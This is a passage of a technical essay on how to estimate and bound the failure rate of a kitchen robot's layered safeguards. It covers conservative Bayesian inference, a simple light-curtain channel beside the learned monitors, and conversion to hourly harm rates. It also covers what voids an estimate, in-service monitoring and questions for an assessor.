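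Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid this. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the worst prior consistent with them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to robots and gives a typical partial belief, 90% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure from some unsafe state is below 0.001.

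Suppose the kitchen team has improved its lighting and hazard list and now estimates from its corrected simulations that the joint miss rate is near 0.1%. The team wants to claim a rate of at most 1%.

1. The team states that it is 80% confident that the rate is 0.1% or lower. It says nothing about how the probability is spread below 0.1% or above it.
2. The worst prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 0.1%, because a stack with a lower rate would be more likely to pass the trials and would earn more credit for passing. It puts the other 20% just above 1%, where the claim is false but clean trials do the least to rule the stack out.
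3. After *n* trials without a joint miss, the first group has weight 0.8 × 0.999ⁿ and the second has weight 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ. The confidence in the claim is the first weight divided by the sum of the two.
4. At 173 trials the weights are 0.673 and 0.035, so the confidence is 95%.

The number of trials depends strongly on the first step:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean trials for 95% confidence in 1% |
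|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

The ordinary zero-failure calculation, which uses no prior, requires about 300 trials. The Bayesian calculation requires more if the team's prior confidence is below about 56%. Unlike the ordinary confidence level, the Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true, given the stated prior belief.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found the same pattern for automated cars. The usual calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

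Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as they looked. If four of five earlier stacks did as well on robots as in simulation, 80% is a reasonable starting point, though five cases are few. Without such a record, a team that chooses 90% because it requires fewer trials is assuming part of its conclusion.

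With this method, no number of clean trials in this example would support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because the stated belief gives no reason to prefer any lower rate.

A single joint miss changes the result a lot. The worst prior then puts the 80% at the lowest rate the team considers possible, because a nearly perfect stack would hardly ever produce the observed miss. If that lowest rate is 0.001%, the team needs about 845 trials in total, compared with about 470 by the ordinary calculation.

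The team can't avoid this by fixing the fault and starting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that Littlewood and Wright showed it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and to assume that the fix changed nothing. Even that assumption may be too optimistic for a retrained monitor, since retraining can make it worse.

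**The worst prior depends on the claim.** Salako and Muhammad study a different claim, that software will handle its next *m* demands without a failure. To be 99% sure of this for the next 46 demands, an assessor who treats every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor specifies only a few points of that prior, the worst case in one of their examples requires 46,861. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one claim to support another always errs towards optimism. A team that changes its claim from "at most 1%" to "no joint miss next year" therefore has to redo the calculation.

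Both calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect, so here too the team should count each scene as one trial, however many times it is repeated.

### A simple channel beside the learned ones

Multiplication is valid, under strict conditions, if one safeguard is so simple that it may have no relevant faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed this argument in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, after one of them had worked on the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The plant's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its back-up is hard-wired. Only the back-up might plausibly have been claimed to be free of faults.

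Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. The argument goes as follows:

1. A fails on a random demand with probability *p*_A.
2. B is either *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail on any demand, or it isn't. The probability that it is imperfect is *p*_B.
3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A fails.
4. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fixed fact that doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a hard demand can't make it more likely. The probability of a system failure is at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

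Shared difficulty rules out multiplying two ordinary miss rates, but it has no effect here because only one of the two probabilities concerns individual demands. Assessors can still have doubts that affect both channels, such as whether anyone understood the hazard correctly. Littlewood and Rushby put all of these doubts into a separate probability, *C*, that both channels fail for a common reason. The bound becomes about *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B. In their example, *C* is 10⁻⁵, *p*_A is 10⁻³ and *p*_B is 10⁻², so the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that is *C*, which improving either channel can't reduce.

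A learned monitor can't be the B channel, because its developers already know that it misses some hazards. For the kitchen robot, B could be a light curtain, a row of beams along the edge of the counter that cuts power to the arm when anything crosses it. To support the argument, it would have to meet these conditions:

- One simple rule covers every demand in its class of hazard. "The arm is still whenever something crosses the beams" might do this for collisions with a person reaching over the counter.
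- It has its own sensor and its own means of stopping the arm. If it shares a brake with the learned safeguards, the brake's failures belong in *C*.
- The developers analyse it against the harm that it should prevent. A proof that it meets a wrong specification doesn't count.
- It has never failed in final testing. A single failure destroys the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel rather than repair it.
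- No other component can overrule it.

An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows why the last condition matters. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. A robot that lets its plan checker dismiss a light curtain's signal as a false alarm would have the same flaw.

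Suppose the kitchen team gives the light curtain a 5% chance of being imperfect and sets *C* at 0.1%. With a 3% joint miss rate for the two learned safeguards, the bound for collisions is 0.1% + 3% × 5%, or 0.25%. But the curtain doesn't protect against drain cleaner in the pan or a sealed can on the burner. If collisions are 40% of the hazardous demands and the learned safeguards jointly miss 3% of each kind, the overall rate falls only from 3% to 1.9%.

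The 0.25% is also an average over two very different cases. Most likely the curtain has no flaw and the rate is near 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that it has a flaw, which every robot with that design would share.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax perfection to *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability so small that the channel would probably never fail in its lifetime. For a reactor that faces about 100 demands in 50 years, that means roughly 10⁻⁴ per demand. A kitchen robot might face 1,000 demands in its lifetime, which would require 10⁻⁵, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots would require 10⁻⁹. No test could show a probability that low, so the claim would have to rest on how simple the device is.

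### The hourly rate

A joint miss rate per demand becomes an hourly rate of harm in three factors:

harm per hour = hazardous demands per hour × joint miss rate × chance that nothing else averts the harm

Assume the original kitchen robot meets one hazardous demand every 20 hours of work, half the rate in the earlier fault-injection example. With a joint miss rate of 3%, it would have 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 joint misses an hour, or one every 667 hours. That hourly rate is 15 times the upper limit of PL a, the weakest functional-safety band, and 150 times the upper limit of SIL 1.

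| Upper limit of the band | Joint miss rate needed at one demand in 20 hours | Trials with no joint miss to show it |
|---|---|---|
| PL a: 10⁻⁴ per hour | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| SIL 1: 10⁻⁵ per hour | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| SIL 2: 10⁻⁶ per hour | 0.002% | 150,000 |

Even the improved stack, at 1%, would have 0.0005 joint misses an hour. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, since reaching a band's number would not by itself give the robot that safety level.

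It is easy to overestimate how much the last factor lowers the rate. If someone in the room prevents the harm in nine of ten joint misses, the original rate falls to 0.00015 an hour, still above the PL a limit. But the nine in ten must be measured on joint misses, not on hazards in general. A person who would notice a knife next to a child may not know that a sealed can on a burner will explode. The factor is 1 when the hazard is a fire and nobody is home. It also mustn't count people's answers to the robot's questions if the team has already counted those questions as catches.

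**The demand rate** is often the least certain of the three. Suppose it comes from 100 supervised hours in which observers saw five hazardous demands. At 97.5% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.117 an hour. The matching upper limit for the joint miss rate is 4.26%. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of 0.005 joint misses an hour at a confidence of at least 95%, which is more than three times the original figure. Littlewood and Rushby describe this rule, from later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo, as "multiply the claims and add the doubts".

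A team can also lower the hourly rate by reducing demands, for instance by forbidding the robot to carry knives when a child is in the room. That would change the mix of demands, so the team would have to measure the joint miss rate again.

### What voids the estimate

An estimate describes one stack in one setting. Any of these changes ends its validity:

| Change | Why the old number no longer applies |
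|---|---|
| A new version of any model | A new safeguard model misses different hazards, and a new planner creates different ones |
| A new prompt, alarm threshold or hazard list | Both safeguards read the same list, so one edit can change both at once |
| A new site, set of users or type of task | The mix of demands changes, and the joint miss rate is an average over that mix |
| A new layer order, or a layer that replans where it used to halt | Later layers receive plans that they never received in testing |

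A provider can change a model without telling the team, as happened in Yang's study, where a different version answered nearly half the batches for one judge. A changed model still needs the new test even if it performs better on average. Bloomfield and colleagues found that retraining could introduce new errors in groups of networks as well as in single ones, and they knew of no theory guaranteeing that the gains outweigh the new errors.

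The old evidence can still count for something. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an assessor can carry over when a car gets new software or moves to another city, given a stated confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same formula applies to the kitchen stack that passed 173 trials. If the team then retrains the monitor, the trials it needs for the same claim are:

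| Confidence that the new stack is no worse | New clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 29 |
| 90% | 163 |
| 80% | 241 |

At 80%, the team needs more than the original 173 trials, because the worst-case prior now includes the possibility that the old stack was excellent and the new one is poor. The old stack's successes don't count against that possibility. Starting again would take 173 trials, but only if the team could separately justify the original 80% belief for the new stack. Zhao and colleagues advise comparing the two calculations and caution against discarding existing knowledge.

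### Monitoring in service

The team also has to detect unannounced changes. Its verdict logs are not enough for this, because they don't record joint misses. Suppose the original robot has met 1,000 hazardous demands at work, and the team has replayed every blocked plan in simulation to see what the other safeguard would have done. The log then holds the 970 demands that at least one safeguard caught. Estimating the rest by assuming independence would again give about 4 joint misses, when the real number is 30.

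Evidence of joint misses therefore has to come from outside the safeguards. Useful sources are emergency stops by users, spikes in contact force, dropped objects, complaints, and human review of a random sample of recordings. A *near-miss* is a joint miss in which luck or a person prevented the harm, and it counts in full towards the joint miss rate.

At a joint miss rate of 1% and one demand every 20 hours, 50 robots each working 8 hours a day would produce about 6 joint misses in 30 days. If the log caught all of them, a month with 12 or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so 12 is a reasonable threshold for stopping to investigate. A month with none would happen by chance only about 1 time in 400, and would more likely mean that the reporting had broken. To estimate the share of near-misses the log catches, the team can safely stage some without telling the people who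 run the log.

The second tool is a fixed set of hazards that the team replays every month and after every change. It should include the 30 known joint misses, the 120 demands that only one safeguard caught, and a sample of the 850 that both caught, because demands in the last two groups can become joint misses. The developers must not train or tune on this set. The team should also record which demands changed outcome, since equal numbers of new and repaired misses would leave the total the same.

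Running the replay set twice on an unchanged stack shows how many verdicts change without a software update. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in a fully virtual simulator, the timing varied from run to run, and they warn that a changed result after an update may therefore not come from the update. Props can also mislead in replays on a real robot. In the same team's laboratory tests with the real cart, the vision network often classified a panel printed with the back of a car as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture.

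A fixed set of scenes can detect changes in the stack but not in the household. If a family buys a gas stove, for example, the effect can show up only in the near-miss log and in new scenes.

### Whether to give a number at all

Some engineers would not claim an hourly failure rate. They think such numbers mislead and should be used only to compare designs. The draft of IEC 61508-6 partly supports them, stating that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The kitchen robot's hourly rate is the product of an uncertain demand rate, a joint miss rate from staged scenes, and a guess about human help. Readers tend to remember the rate and forget the conditions it depends on. Developers can also improve the number without making the robot safer. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below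 about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, whatever the calculation gives.

Comparing two safeguard stacks requires most of the same assumptions as claiming a failure rate. Suppose stack X misses 1% of hazards in good light and 10% in dim light, while stack Y misses 2% in both. If a tenth of hazards occur in dim light, X misses 1.9% overall and is slightly better than Y. If a fifth do, X misses 2.8% and is worse. A team that doesn't know what share of hazards occur in dim light can't rank the two stacks or give an overall failure rate for X.

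Someone also has to decide whether the robot may enter a home, and without an estimate of the rate, that decision rests on an unstated guess. Dung and Mai concede that the overlap between AI safety methods is inherently uncertain, but they argue that knowing about shared failures helps to estimate the overall risk. Werling and colleagues report that BMW's quantitative framework supported regulatory approval of its traffic-jam system. The framework also tests how sensitive the result is to each input, which addresses part of the complaint about false precision.

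The two sides disagree less if rejecting a robot and accepting one are treated as separate questions. The kitchen robot's estimated failure rate of 0.0015 an hour is 150 times the SIL 1 limit, and no plausible correction to its inputs would close that gap, so the estimate is good enough to reject the robot. A claim of 10⁻⁷ an hour for the same kind of stack would depend almost entirely on assumptions that nobody could test, so the sceptics are right about acceptance, and that number should not decide anything by itself.

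### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who receives a claimed joint miss rate can ask the developer:

1. What counts as one demand, and how many different scenes produced the total?
2. Did both safeguards judge the same demands, and did anyone then test the assembled stack in its deployed order?
3. Does the calculation multiply solo miss rates anywhere? If so, what shows that the safeguards fail independently?
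4. Who wrote the test hazards, and did they use the same list as the safeguards?
5. Which evidence shaped the prior belief, and which did the team keep for the final test?
6. How many joint misses did the team find and fix along the way, and are they still in the count?
7. What is the upper confidence limit, as well as the best estimate?
8. How many hours of observation support the demand rate?
9. Did the team measure the chance that something else averts harm on joint misses, or on all hazards?
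10. Which model versions, prompts, thresholds and hazard list produced the number, and does the robot use exactly those today?
11. What result in service would make the developer withdraw the claim, and who has the authority to stop the robots when it occurs?
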